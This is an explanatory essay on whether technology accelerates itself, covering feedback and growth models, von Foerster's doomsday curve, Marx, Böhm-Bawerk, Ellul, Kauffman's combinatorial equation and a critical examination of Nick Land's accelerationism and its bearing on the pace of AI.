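# Does technology accelerate itself, and what would that mean for the pace of AI?

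## What does it mean to say that technology accelerates itself?

People who say that technology accelerates itself mean that new tools, machines and methods make the next ones easier to produce, so each technical change helps speed up later change. Economists have built versions of this idea into models of growth, and historians have argued over how much control it leaves people. The philosopher Nick Land (2017) summed up the best-known version in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, where he described commerce and industry driving each other in a runaway process that has mankind as its "temporary host".

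Land's theory belongs to accelerationism, a family of theories that treat capitalist and technological acceleration as the central fact of modernity, and often as something to go along with or intensify. Far-right extremists use the same word for something separate, a strategy of bringing down existing societies through violence.

### Negative and positive feedback

Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room warms past it. The governor on a steam engine controls speed in a similar way. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outwards as the engine speeds up. Their movement narrows a valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows. In both devices, a change sets off a response in the opposite direction. Engineers call this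 negative feedback, and it tends to hold a system steady.

In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, a workshop that builds metal-cutting lathes can use one lathe to make a better one. A lathe's precision depends partly on the screw that moves its cutting tool, and a lathe can cut screws. If the workshop cuts a slightly more accurate screw, it can fit that screw to the next lathe, which can then cut an even more accurate one. Feedback is called positive even when its effects are bad, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing.

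Most real systems contain both positive and negative feedback loops. The workshop's better lathes may sell well and pay for more experiments, but skilled machinists are scarce, and eventually everyone who wants a lathe will have one. We therefore can't conclude much from a positive loop without knowing how strong it is and what counteracts it.

### Three patterns of growth

The strength of the feedback matters because positive feedback can produce growth of quite different shapes. To compare them, suppose a single number, A, stands for the level of technology and starts at 1, though nobody has such a measure. The growth rate is the yearly gain in A as a percentage of the level already reached.

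Linear growth involves no feedback. A gains 0.05 every year whatever its level, so it takes 20 years to reach 2 and another 20 to reach 3. Because the yearly gain stays the same as A grows, the growth rate falls from 5% at the start to 2.5% when A reaches 2.

With exponential growth, the gain is proportional to the level, as in a savings account that pays a steady 5% a year. The equation is dA/dt = 0.05A, where A is the level and dA/dt is the speed at which it changes. A doubles about every 14 years. This is already positive feedback, because a larger A brings a larger gain, but the growth rate stays at 5%.

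In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the level, so the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.05A². The growth rate is 5% when A is 1, 10% when A is 2 and 20% when A is 4. The first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 20 years. The equation also implies that 1/A, which starts at 1, falls by 0.05 a year, so it reaches zero in year 20 and A becomes infinite.

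| Pattern | Equation | Year A reaches 2 | Year A reaches 4 | Year A reaches 8 | Year A reaches 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = 0.05 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 300 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = 0.05A | 13.9 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 55.5 |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = 0.05A² | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |

Self-acceleration, in the strict sense, means a growth rate that rises because of past growth. The hyperbolic pattern is the only one in the table that qualifies. Exponential growth can feel like acceleration because each year adds more than the last, but its growth rate stays constant, so calling technology exponential is a weaker claim than calling it self-accelerating.

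Feedback can be weaker still. If the yearly gain is proportional to the square root of A (dA/dt = 0.05√A), past growth still makes each later gain larger, but successive doublings take longer, at roughly 17, 23 and 33 years. The pattern of growth depends on the power to which A is raised in the equation. If the power is above one, the growth rate rises and A becomes infinite at a finite date; if it is one, growth is exponential; if it is below one, the growth rate declines. Two people can therefore agree that technology helps to produce technology and still expect very different futures because they disagree about this power.

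David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows how the strong case can arise from ordinary economic assumptions. His example is an imaginary economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, its people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. By the same reasoning, tripling the stocks raises output ninefold, to 36, compared with the fourfold rise a generation earlier.

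This loop depends on technology because any number of people can use an idea at once, while only one person at a time can use a drill. A single discovery can therefore raise what the whole economy produces with the same workers and machines. If technology stood still, or improved at a fixed pace set from outside the economy, as in Robert Solow's growth model, output could not keep accelerating in this way. Roodman's arithmetic shows that the loop is coherent, but not how much of their output real societies turn into better technology, or whether each further improvement takes more resources than the last.

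### Why no real process reaches infinity

No quantity of machines, people or goods can be infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop being accurate before the date on which it reaches infinity. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a famous example in 1960. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. On the curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to half a year by late 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

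On 13 November 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The exact date had always been a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and his calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the curve stayed accurate until about 1993. By Roodman's figures, however, the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, so the curve gave fairly accurate totals for some 25 years after the acceleration had ended. So a curve's good fit to the level of something is weak evidence that the feedback loop that raised it is still operating.

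Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and probably expected the failure. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), the 1960 paper suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would produce a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

Technological growth also has limits. The smooth equation treats innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to build and adopt, and Roodman points out that a process with such delays can reach enormous values but never infinity. Growth can also consume what it depends on. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy and let production deplete them, explosive growth turned into collapse. An epidemic slows for the same reason, as it runs out of people to infect. *Leverage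 Points*, a summary of the systems analyst Donella Meadows's ideas, gives the general rule that a balancing loop eventually catches up with a reinforcing one, or the reinforcing one destroys itself.

These limits prevent A from becoming infinite, but they don't rule out the acceleration before that point. In the numerical example, A has already grown sixteenfold with more than a year left before it would become infinite. A real process that followed the curve that far and then levelled off would still have transformed whatever A measures.

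### Four claims that come apart

Writers who describe technology as a runaway process usually claim more than that its growth rate is rising, and each further claim needs its own argument. Some say that technology is autonomous, meaning that it develops by its own logic and human decisions do not govern it. Some say that it has a fixed destination, so civilisation will arrive at much the same technologies whatever anyone does. Some also say that the acceleration is good.

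A forest fire accelerates itself without being autonomous. Burning trees dry and ignite the trees beside them, so a larger fire spreads faster, but firefighters can still put it out. A crew that arrives an hour late faces a bigger fire and may fail to put it out. Whether it fails depends on the crew, the water and the wind, so knowing that the fire accelerates itself isn't enough to predict the outcome.

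A lack of control also does not imply a fixed destination. No one governs how the English language changes, and no one in Chaucer's day could have worked out what it would become. The political theorist Langdon Winner described technology in similar terms. The teaching notes *Technological Determinism* summarise his view as being that people may control individual developments, but innovation as a whole drifts, and its unintended consequences accumulate as everyone adapts to them. Such drift could lead to many different outcomes.

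An inevitable technological outcome can also be bad. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares possible inventions to balls in an urn. People have so far drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do some harm, and they cannot put a ball back. If the urn contains a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, continued research will eventually draw it out, so inevitability would make the outlook worse.

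### Which technologies, in what order, and when

The idea that technology has a fixed destination can mean several things, because people might control some features of technical change and not others. They might influence which technologies ever appear, in what order, or when. This is partly why technological determinism, the view that factors other than human choice fix the course of technology or its effects on society, comes in strong and weak forms. Strong determinists hold that people influence none of these features, while weaker ones accept that people may influence some.

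The economist Robert Heilbroner took the weaker kind of position in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that production technology follows one broad sequence, in which the steam-mill comes after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity, because each stage needs knowledge and skills that only the earlier stages supply. A steam engine, for example, requires foundries that can cast large iron cylinders accurately, as well as some understanding of steam. Heilbroner called the evidence suggestive at best, and warned that whatever order events took can easily look necessary in hindsight.

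A fixed order, however, doesn't determine when each advance will happen. Heilbroner declined to offer "future timetables", and noted that Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used one to run a mill. Societies also influence where technology advances. Inventors introduced interchangeable parts in France and independently in England, but the system didn't become established in either country because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive.

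Heilbroner thought the autonomy of technology also depended on circumstances. Under a market system, technical change takes on "the attributes of autonomous process" because thousands of separate buyers and sellers decide what spreads, and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. No one controls the outcome today, but stronger institutions would make control possible.

### Why people ask this about AI

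Earlier machines sped up research mostly indirectly, by making societies richer or instruments better. AI systems can take over part of the research itself, including research on AI, which would greatly shorten the time between one generation of technology and the next. Roodman judged AI the most plausible source of a new economic explosion if the long-run pattern of growth continues. Whether technology accelerates itself matters to people who must decide how fast to build such systems, though some of those building them say there is little real choice to make.

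Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, state that view most clearly in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, and that bans "will only delay the inevitable". They leave the timing open, and have to, because they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Their case that full automation would be good rests on separate predictions about medical cures and material abundance. The stream analogy also doesn't involve self-acceleration, since the slope alone is enough to bring the water to the valley floor.

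In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago rejects the idea that technology's destination is fixed. He defends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This requires some control over the order in which technologies arrive, but it does not require stopping technology as a whole or showing that its growth rate has stopped rising.

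## Why might competition and invention speed each other up?

If technology accelerates itself, something must connect one advance to the next. Firms might innovate because their rivals do, better tools might free people to build more tools, and each invention might supply parts for later ones. Other writers described all three loops before Nick Land, who based his own theory partly on the first two. Taken alone, most of these loops explain why technology keeps advancing but not why it would speed up.

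### Competition as a treadmill

Karl Marx explained the pressure to innovate with a worked example in *Capital Volume One*. A firm's workers make 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses 6 pence of materials and sells for 12 pence, and the day's wages come to 60 pence. The firm takes in 144 pence, pays out 132 and keeps 12. If it finds a way to make 24 articles in the same hours, it needs to sell twice as many, so it cuts the price to 10 pence. Its daily profit still rises to 36 pence.

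Using the same figures, suppose the innovator, Firm A, has a competitor, Firm B, that keeps the old method. If B matches A's price, it takes in 120 pence a day, pays out 132 and loses 12, so it must copy A's method or close. Once B has copied it, the price settles at 9 pence on Marx's theory that goods exchange according to the labour they require. Each firm again makes a profit of 12 pence a day, although it now produces twice as many articles.

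| Stage | Price | Firm A's daily profit | Firm B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 12 pence | 12 pence | 12 pence |
| Only A uses the new method | 10 pence | 36 pence | −12 pence |
| Both use the new method | 9 pence | 12 pence | 12 pence |

Most economists today reject the labour theory of value, but the argument doesn't depend on it. It only requires rivals to undercut each other until the extra profit is gone, after which the race starts again. Marx had already argued in *Wage Labour and Capital* that competition gives firms "no respite", because each advantage lasts only until rivals copy it.

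This explains why firms keep innovating even if none of them cares about technical progress as such. But they can do so at a steady pace. If every round of innovation takes ten years and doubles output per worker, productivity grows by about 7% a year. For that rate to rise, the rounds would have to become shorter or the gains larger. Marx did think that competition grew fiercer as machines grew more powerful, since an expensive machine pays for itself only in a larger market. Firms then have more to lose, but that doesn't necessarily help them find the next improvement sooner.

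Competition can even discourage invention. Firm A earns its extra 24 pence a day only until B adopts the new method. If the method costs 2,400 pence to develop, A needs a lead of 100 days to recover the money. If B could copy it within a week, A would have no reason to pay for the research.

### Money that has to keep moving

To explain why a successful owner would reinvest profits instead of spending them, Marx compared two kinds of exchange. A peasant who sells corn and buys clothes turns a commodity into money and the money into another commodity (C–M–C). The sequence ends there, because the peasant wanted the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 turns money into a commodity and the commodity into more money (M–C–M′). The merchant has the same reason to invest the £110 as the original £100, so the circuit has no natural end. For a manufacturer, *Capital Volume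 II* adds a middle stage in which workers turn the purchased materials into something worth more.

Competition forces firms to reinvest this way, since a firm that stops expanding falls behind its rivals. In Marx's example, a spinning-mill owner's capital of £10,000 brings in £2,000 a year. If he invests that £2,000, it brings in £400, which in turn brings in £80. An owner who reinvests everything therefore has £12,000 after one year and £14,400 after two. The growth rate stays at 20%, so this is exponential growth, not self-acceleration.

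Marx expected the rate of profit to fall, and the two firms show why. At the end of the example each spends 204 pence a day on materials and wages to earn its 12 pence, compared with 132 pence at the start, so the return on its outlay has dropped from about 9% to 6%. *Capital Vol. III Part III* gives a larger case, in which a capital of 1,000 earns 500, or 50%, and a later capital of 4,000 earns 1,000, or 25%. Total profit has doubled while the rate of profit has halved. Marx thought that accumulation would also grow in total but at a declining rate, although cheaper machinery and cheaper necessities could delay the fall. Economists still dispute whether profit rates tend to fall. Even so, Marx did not infer from capitalism's drive to innovate that growth rates must rise.

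### Taking the long way round

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, described a different loop, in which people give up some consumption now to build tools that will produce more later. His chapter *The Nature of Capital* begins with a peasant who needs water from a spring away from his house. He can walk there and drink from his hands whenever he is thirsty. He can make an axe, fell a tree and spend a day hollowing out a log to make a pail. Or he can fell several trees and build a wooden channel that brings water to his door. Each method takes longer to prepare than the one before but delivers far more water. Böhm-Bawerk called such methods roundabout and defined capital as the intermediate products made along the way.

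The peasant needs support while he builds. Böhm-Bawerk imagined a castaway who needs all ten hours of his working day to gather enough berries to stay alive. He can never make a bow, however useful it would be. If nine hours are enough, he can spend the tenth making a bow and arrows, and finish them after a month, or thirty hours of work. He then needs less time to get food and has more time to make axes and nails. Whole societies work in a similar way. If the machines and half-finished goods left from earlier years will cover half of this year's needs, half of this year's labour is free for projects that will produce goods in later years.

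So capital helps produce more capital, but two things weaken the loop. Tools wear out, so the castaway must spend one hour in ten replacing arrows just to keep the same number. The gains from longer preparation also shrink. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, a man with bare hands can cut 2 cubic feet of wood a day, and a stone axe that took three days to make raises this to 10. Six days' work on a better axe might double the extra 8 cubic feet to 16. But a thousand times the preparation could not multiply the extra by a thousand, because one man cannot cut 8,000 cubic feet in a day. If upkeep grows with the stock of tools while each addition helps less, saving alone makes the castaway richer only up to a point.

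New inventions can lift that ceiling. Böhm-Bawerk guessed that gunpowder made hunting perhaps 50% more productive and quarrying a hundred times as productive. But he treated inventions as given, so his theory explains how a society uses a discovery, not why discoveries would arrive faster. Inventions also don't always lengthen the route. Böhm-Bawerk later reported an objection from a critic, Mr White, that drilling for oil had replaced the much longer process of sending ships to the Arctic for whales.

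### Ellul's self-augmentation

In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul tried to explain where inventions come from. He used "technique" to mean efficient methods of every kind, including machinery, office organisation, teaching and propaganda. He thought technique had reached a stage where it was "progressing almost without decisive intervention by man", and he called this self-augmentation.

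Part of his explanation is that techniques create problems that only further techniques seem able to solve. For example, waste from disposal units in household sinks pollutes rivers, and engineers then have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. Techniques also spread beyond their original use. Military planners devised operational research, the mathematical study of decisions, and people soon applied it to decisions of all kinds.

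Ellul summed up the process in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. He allowed that some techniques can stall and that societies can collapse and lose some of their methods. These exceptions make the law hard to test, because a defender can explain any loss as a local setback or part of a collapse.

His second law is that technical progress tends to follow a geometric progression, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. That is exponential growth, so the law, even if true, falls short of self-acceleration. His main statistic also shows exponential growth. He reported that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which is a constant growth rate of about 7% a year and a total increase of about 33,000-fold. The number of people is also little evidence of how much each of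 them discovers.

Nobody directs the process because, as Ellul pointed out, progress comes from thousands of small contributions, such as the ideas workers drop into a factory suggestion box. When enough have accumulated, almost any competent specialist can take the next step. He cited atomic research, which had reached nearly the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France by 1939. He also thought that refusing an efficient method was hopeless, because whoever refuses it loses to those who use it. In his view, for example, a country attacked with propaganda can reply only with propaganda.

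The atomic example supports only part of this. It suggests that no single physicist was indispensable, but Ellul noted that invasion, defeat and shortages held back the European programmes and left the lead to the United States. Even if researchers are interchangeable, the results can still depend heavily on what governments and armies do. His argument about refusal is stronger where rivals can destroy whoever falls behind, as in war or in the price competition between Firms A and B. It is weaker for sink disposal units, because a town could have banned them without being conquered by its neighbours.

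### Choices that people stop noticing

That town could have banned the units instead of treating the river. Ellul's sequence looks automatic only because he leaves this option out. Langdon Winner's criticism in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) centres on omissions of this kind. He agreed that people have good reason to feel that technology is out of control, but he traced much of the trouble to decisions they had made and then forgotten, or had never recognised as decisions. In his reading of *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein builds a creature, runs away from it and tries to forget it, and this neglect leads to the disaster.

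Suppose a city requires every new shop to provide parking, spends its transport budget on roads and lets its tram lines close. Thirty years later, its residents can't buy food without driving. Councils and voters created the demand for more roads, one decision at a time, although it now seems to come from the car itself. Winner also described how people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have, so the city's planners may end up judging their work by how fast the traffic moves.

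Competition between Marx's two firms also depends on people's choices, because patent law determines whether B may copy A's method and competition law determines whether the two may agree to stop undercutting each other. Winner's criticism counts against the idea that technology follows a logic of its own, but people can still be stuck with the results of what they chose. The city would need decades and a great deal of money to rebuild its tram lines, and no single resident could do it.

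### Invention as recombination

Ellul also wrote that the more techniques there are, the more ways there are to combine them, which suggests growth faster than his geometric progression. The economist W. Brian Arthur built *The Nature of Technology* (2009) around this idea, describing new technologies as combinations of existing ones. An early car, for instance, joined an internal-combustion engine to the wheels, axles and steering of a carriage.

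The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty parts can form 190 pairs, about four times as many, and 1,048,555 groups, about a thousand times as many.

Almost all of these groups are useless, because the parts have to work together. Suppose any two parts have a one-in-ten chance of being compatible, and a device works only if every part is compatible with every other. Three parts form three pairs, so a group of three has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. Five parts form ten pairs, so the chance falls to one in ten billion. From twenty parts, an inventor could expect about 19 working pairs and one working trio, and almost certainly nothing larger.

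Even so, pairs alone would be enough for explosive growth if a constant share of them, say one in ten, were useful. The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of parts, so the yearly gain would too. This is hyperbolic growth, with dA/dt proportional to A², where A is the number of parts. The useful share could be however small, as long as it didn't fall.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman turned the idea into an equation. He uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists, and *The TAP equation* (2022), named after his theory of the adjacent possible, analyses several versions of the formula. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) gives a simple one, in which the number of things added at each step, ΔM, is:

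$$\Delta M = \alpha \binom{M}{1} + \alpha^2 \binom{M}{2} + \dots + \alpha^M \binom{M}{M}$$

M is the number of things that already exist. Each bracketed term counts the ways to choose a group of one size from them: single things first, then pairs, then trios and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how many of those choices produce something new. Because the power of α rises with the size of the group, larger combinations succeed less often. By the binomial theorem, the whole sum equals (1 + α)^M − 1, which makes the equation easy to run. With α at 0.1 and ten things at the start, it gives these results:

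| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of things | 10 | 14 | 20 | 36 | 67 | 666 |
| Growth during that step | – | 17% | 23% | 41% | 85% | 893% |

At step 9 the total has 28 digits. The growth rate rises from the beginning, although the change looks modest for several steps. In *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, Andrecut (2023) attributes the explosion to positive feedback, in which new items become ingredients for the next ones. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the equation in continuous time produces hyperbolic curves that reach infinity at a finite date.

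Changing the assumptions can restrain this growth. One version in *The TAP equation* removes a fixed share of existing things at every step, as when a technology falls out of use. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* describes other researchers' work in which the ageing of old elements prevents growth from reaching infinity in some cases. When Andrecut let the process spread through space, innovation travelled in waves that sustained new items in some conditions and led to extinction in others.

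The evidence for the equation is thin. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* reports that the equation roughly fits the growing complexity of human tools, of living species over 4 billion years, and of atoms and molecules over 13.8 billion years, and takes this range as a sign that the equation captures something fundamental. The range could equally mean that the equation can fit almost anything that starts slowly and then rises sharply, in which case the fit would be weak evidence that combination was the cause. In *Biocosmology* (2022), Kauffman and his co-authors themselves call the equation "simplistic and deterministic".

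It also leaves out the inventors. The 666 things at step 8 can form more than 10^200 groups, and nobody could examine more than a tiny fraction of them. If people can test only a fixed number of combinations a year, and a constant share of those tests succeed, the stock of inventions grows linearly, however large the adjacent possible becomes.

### When the growth rate would rise

Competition also matters because it can push firms to pay for more testing. Imagine an economy with 100 useful techniques that tests 1,000 combinations a year. One test in a hundred succeeds, so it gains 10 techniques a year, a growth rate of 10%. Some years later it has 200 techniques and twice the income. Its firms, afraid of falling behind, put the extra money into research and run 2,000 tests a year. They find 20 new techniques a year, so the growth rate is still 10%.

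Suppose that better instruments have also halved the cost of a test. The same firms can now run 4,000 tests and find 40 new techniques, so the growth rate has doubled to 20%. In this case competition and invention speed each other up, because competition leads firms to spend income on research, and research raises income and makes further research cheaper.

But firms may have already found the easiest combinations. If only one test in 200 now succeeds, the 4,000 tests yield 20 techniques and growth is back to 10%. If one in 400 succeeds, they yield 10 and growth falls to 5%, even though the firms compete as hard as ever and run four times as many tests as before. Whether the growth rate rises therefore depends on returns to research, meaning how much more progress a given increase in research effort yields as ideas get harder to find.

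## What does Nick Land claim, and does his argument hold?

Nick Land started from the loops that Marx and Böhm-Bawerk described, but he reached a much stronger conclusion than either. He thinks commerce and technology have merged into a single process, which he and later writers call techno-capital. In his view, this process speeds itself up, escapes human control and amounts to an artificial intelligence.

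Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the early 1990s. He gave his talk "Meltdown" there in the spring of 1994 to an audience of academics, artists, hackers and DJs, according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, an experimental group at Warwick that included Land, published the text, which mixes philosophy with science fiction. Land made the argument more technically in *Teleoplexy* (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#Accelerate*, and more directly in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism.

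### From Deleuze and Guattari to Land

Much of Land's vocabulary comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They used "deterritorialization" to mean people and things coming loose from the places, customs and rules that held them. Suppose the families of a village have always grazed sheep on common land. A landowner fences it off and sells the wool abroad, and the families move to a town to look for wages. Use of the land and work on it used to depend on custom, and now depend on price. In the town, the families may settle into a new order, with its own churches, clubs and loyalties. Deleuze and Guattari called this opposite movement "reterritorialization" and thought capitalism produced both.

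Land treats deterritorialization as positive feedback, and whatever restores order as negative feedback. The concepts in each pair only partly overlap. A car factory that moves from Detroit to Mexico has left its old setting, but it may produce cars no faster than before.

Deleuze and Guattari were on the left, and in the passage that accelerationists quote most often, they ask what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to go further in the market's direction instead, and borrowed the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche. Land finds a precedent in Marx, who said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution.

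Land kept the advice but changed its purpose. Deleuze and Guattari describe groups of people freeing themselves from capital, but in Land's version, as Tuomas (2022) points out in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, capital frees itself from people. Land also dismissed the warnings about deterritorialization that Deleuze and Guattari added in 1980. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê asked him about their intentions, and Land replied that they had no authority over him. Land can use their ideas as he likes, but he then has to show for himself that capitalism's disruptions outpace every new form of order.

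The critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent of the position, coined the name "accelerationism" nearly four decades after *Anti-Oedipus*. Some people who saw capital as a runaway process rejected it. The French writer Jacques Camatte argued in the 1970s that capital had become independent of human will, and concluded that people should abandon the whole system.

### Land's argument, step by step

Land writes in dense, separate assertions and never sets out his premises in order. Put together, the three texts contain this argument:

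1. Commerce and industry drive each other in a positive feedback loop. Profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits.
2. As the loop closes, it relies less on anything outside it and becomes more autonomous.
3. The loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, so tools that people made for their own ends become ends in themselves.
4. A process that keeps improving its own means in this way is a kind of intelligence, so capital is a kind of artificial intelligence.
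5. Politics acts as a brake on the process, as a governor does on a steam engine.
6. The brake fails, because acceleration leaves less and less time to decide anything.

If all six claims are true, people can neither steer nor stop the process, and its later stages may not include them. Land wrote in *Meltdown* that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

### Feedback and a missed date

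Commerce and industry do reinforce each other, but Land overstates what follows from this. In *Teleoplexy* he wrote that acceleration is normal in any circuit stimulated by its own output, and that feedback produces only "explosions and traps". But such a circuit can also produce exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays constant.

In *Meltdown*, Land described self-acceleration in the strict sense. He listed thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap between thresholds halves each time, from 256 years down to 1. If the pattern continued, the gaps after 2011 would add up to one year, so the series would end in 2012.

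Von Foerster fitted his doomsday curve to population estimates, but the gaps between Land's dates are exact powers of two, which suggests that he chose the rule first and worked out the dates from it. The series failed as a forecast, and calling it hyperstition, as admirers might prefer to, would not make it evidence that technology was accelerating. Hyperstition is Land's word for a fiction that helps to make itself real.

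Land had become more careful by 2014. In *Teleoplexy* he allowed that research might confirm or refute the runaway process, and he wrote that explosions last only in very unusual cases. He therefore expected modern civilisation to concern itself mostly with controlled explosions, meaning government and regulation. But controlled explosions need not produce acceleration, since a car engine runs on them and can hold a constant speed for hours.

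He also suggested how to measure the process. The price of a company or a machine includes investors' forecasts of what it will produce, so a complete and accurate set of prices would show how much the economy could do. But Land listed reasons to distrust actual prices, including government control of money and attempts to manipulate markets for political ends. He concluded that only the process itself could finish the calculation, which means nobody else can check whether the process is accelerating.

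Technological acceleration might also destroy the conditions it depends on. Land expects a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence overtakes human minds. Tuomas contrasts this vision with the threat of climate change. An economy that loses harvests, ports and power stations could stall long before it builds a machine that intelligent.

### Does acceleration need capitalism?

Land also assumes that capitalism in particular is what accelerates. Williams and Srnicek (2013), in *#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, denied this and founded left-accelerationism. They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that capitalism moves fast but only within fixed limits. Patricia Reed, another contributor to Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, compared this kind of movement to a fairground ride that spins its passengers without taking them anywhere.

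According to the manifesto, capitalism had begun to hold technology back. Companies fought over patents and sold slightly better gadgets, while the space travel people had once expected never came. The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that the working day would shrink to three hours, but it hadn't. Williams and Srnicek wanted to keep the existing networks of production, finance and logistics but plan their use collectively. Their model was Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile in the early 1970s to manage the economy with the help of computers. They admitted it had not succeeded, and blamed the political and technical limits of the time.

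Their complaint about gadgets has held up poorly, since private companies have built most of the leading AI systems. Land made a different objection in his 2017 introduction, where he wrote that anything able to accelerate society consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so anti-capitalist acceleration is impossible.

This settles the matter by definition. If "capital" means whatever speeds technology up, then a government laboratory that makes discoveries faster counts as capital even if it never sells anything. The claim that capital accelerates is then trivially true and implies nothing about private ownership, markets or profit. To make the claim about capital in the usual sense, Land needs evidence that public planning could not do the same job. He was less dismissive earlier, in *Teleoplexy*, where he thought left-accelerationists might use a state to disrupt the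 process.

Land was right that left accelerationism didn't last. He wrote that by 2017 it had turned back into traditional socialist politics, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, agrees that what remains of it is more restrained.

### Tools that become the purpose

Land thinks that better means of production become the purpose of production across the whole economy. For example, a baker might open a shop to support her family. When a rival buys a faster oven and cuts his prices, she has to spend her profits on an oven too, and later on a van and scheduling software for deliveries. She makes each purchase to keep the shop open, but after twenty years most of the profit has gone into equipment and her family has seen little of it.

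Lê defends a broader version. He defines capitalism by two features: competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, and it shows which means are better through lower costs and higher profits. He connects this to Nietzsche's idea that people who think they want power for the sake of something else have wanted power itself all along.

The philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks this reasoning in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He quotes Land as arguing that if everything people want leads through Pythia, Land's name for an imagined superintelligent machine, then Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but his aim is still to write. The baker likewise needs her oven to keep the shop, but she would gladly avoid the expense if her rival did too.

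Lê also compares Land's view to instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety that agents with almost any final goal will seek some of the same means, such as resources. This comparison supports Negarestani's position more than Land's. If an agent gathers resources to cure malaria, its final goal is still to cure malaria, and Lê himself remarks that the theorists of instrumental convergence never fully reverse means and ends.

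Land supplies further evidence against the premise. He complains to Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, spending the wealth it produces on social projects when they could reinvest it in production. He means this as a criticism of politics, but if societies do spend that wealth on pensions, schools and hospitals, their economies still serve purposes other than growth.

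### Capital as artificial intelligence

Tuomas quotes Land as saying in an interview that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. Land counts the economist Friedrich Hayek as an influence, and here he takes one of Hayek's ideas much further. Hayek admired markets for using information that no single person has. For example, when frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price of coffee rises, so cafés in other countries buy less and farmers in Vietnam plant more, without anyone having to know about the frost or work out a plan.

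In *Teleoplexy*, Land coined the title word for a system whose means have become its ends and which behaves as though it had its own purposes. He called such a system "indistinguishable from intelligence". He also thought markets would eventually fund machines that could improve themselves, making capital an artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense.

This argument does not show that markets can plan. Natural selection produced the eye without foresight, and biologists describe its results as if they had purposes while knowing that nobody intended them. The coffee market also adjusts to frost without foresight. People worry about losing control of an AI system because it might form a plan, predict their countermeasures and work around them, and a price rise does none of these things. Companies plan, but against one another, and the market has no plan of its own that would unite them.

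Land's favourite economists disagree about whether the market is autonomous. Lê notes that Ludwig von Mises, whose *Human Action* he and Land both admire, repeatedly rejected the idea of the market as a machine that runs itself and traced everything that happens in it to individuals' decisions. Lê sides with Hayek, who emphasised the order that emerges without anyone's design. But an unplanned order, such as a language, can still depend on individual choices at every step.

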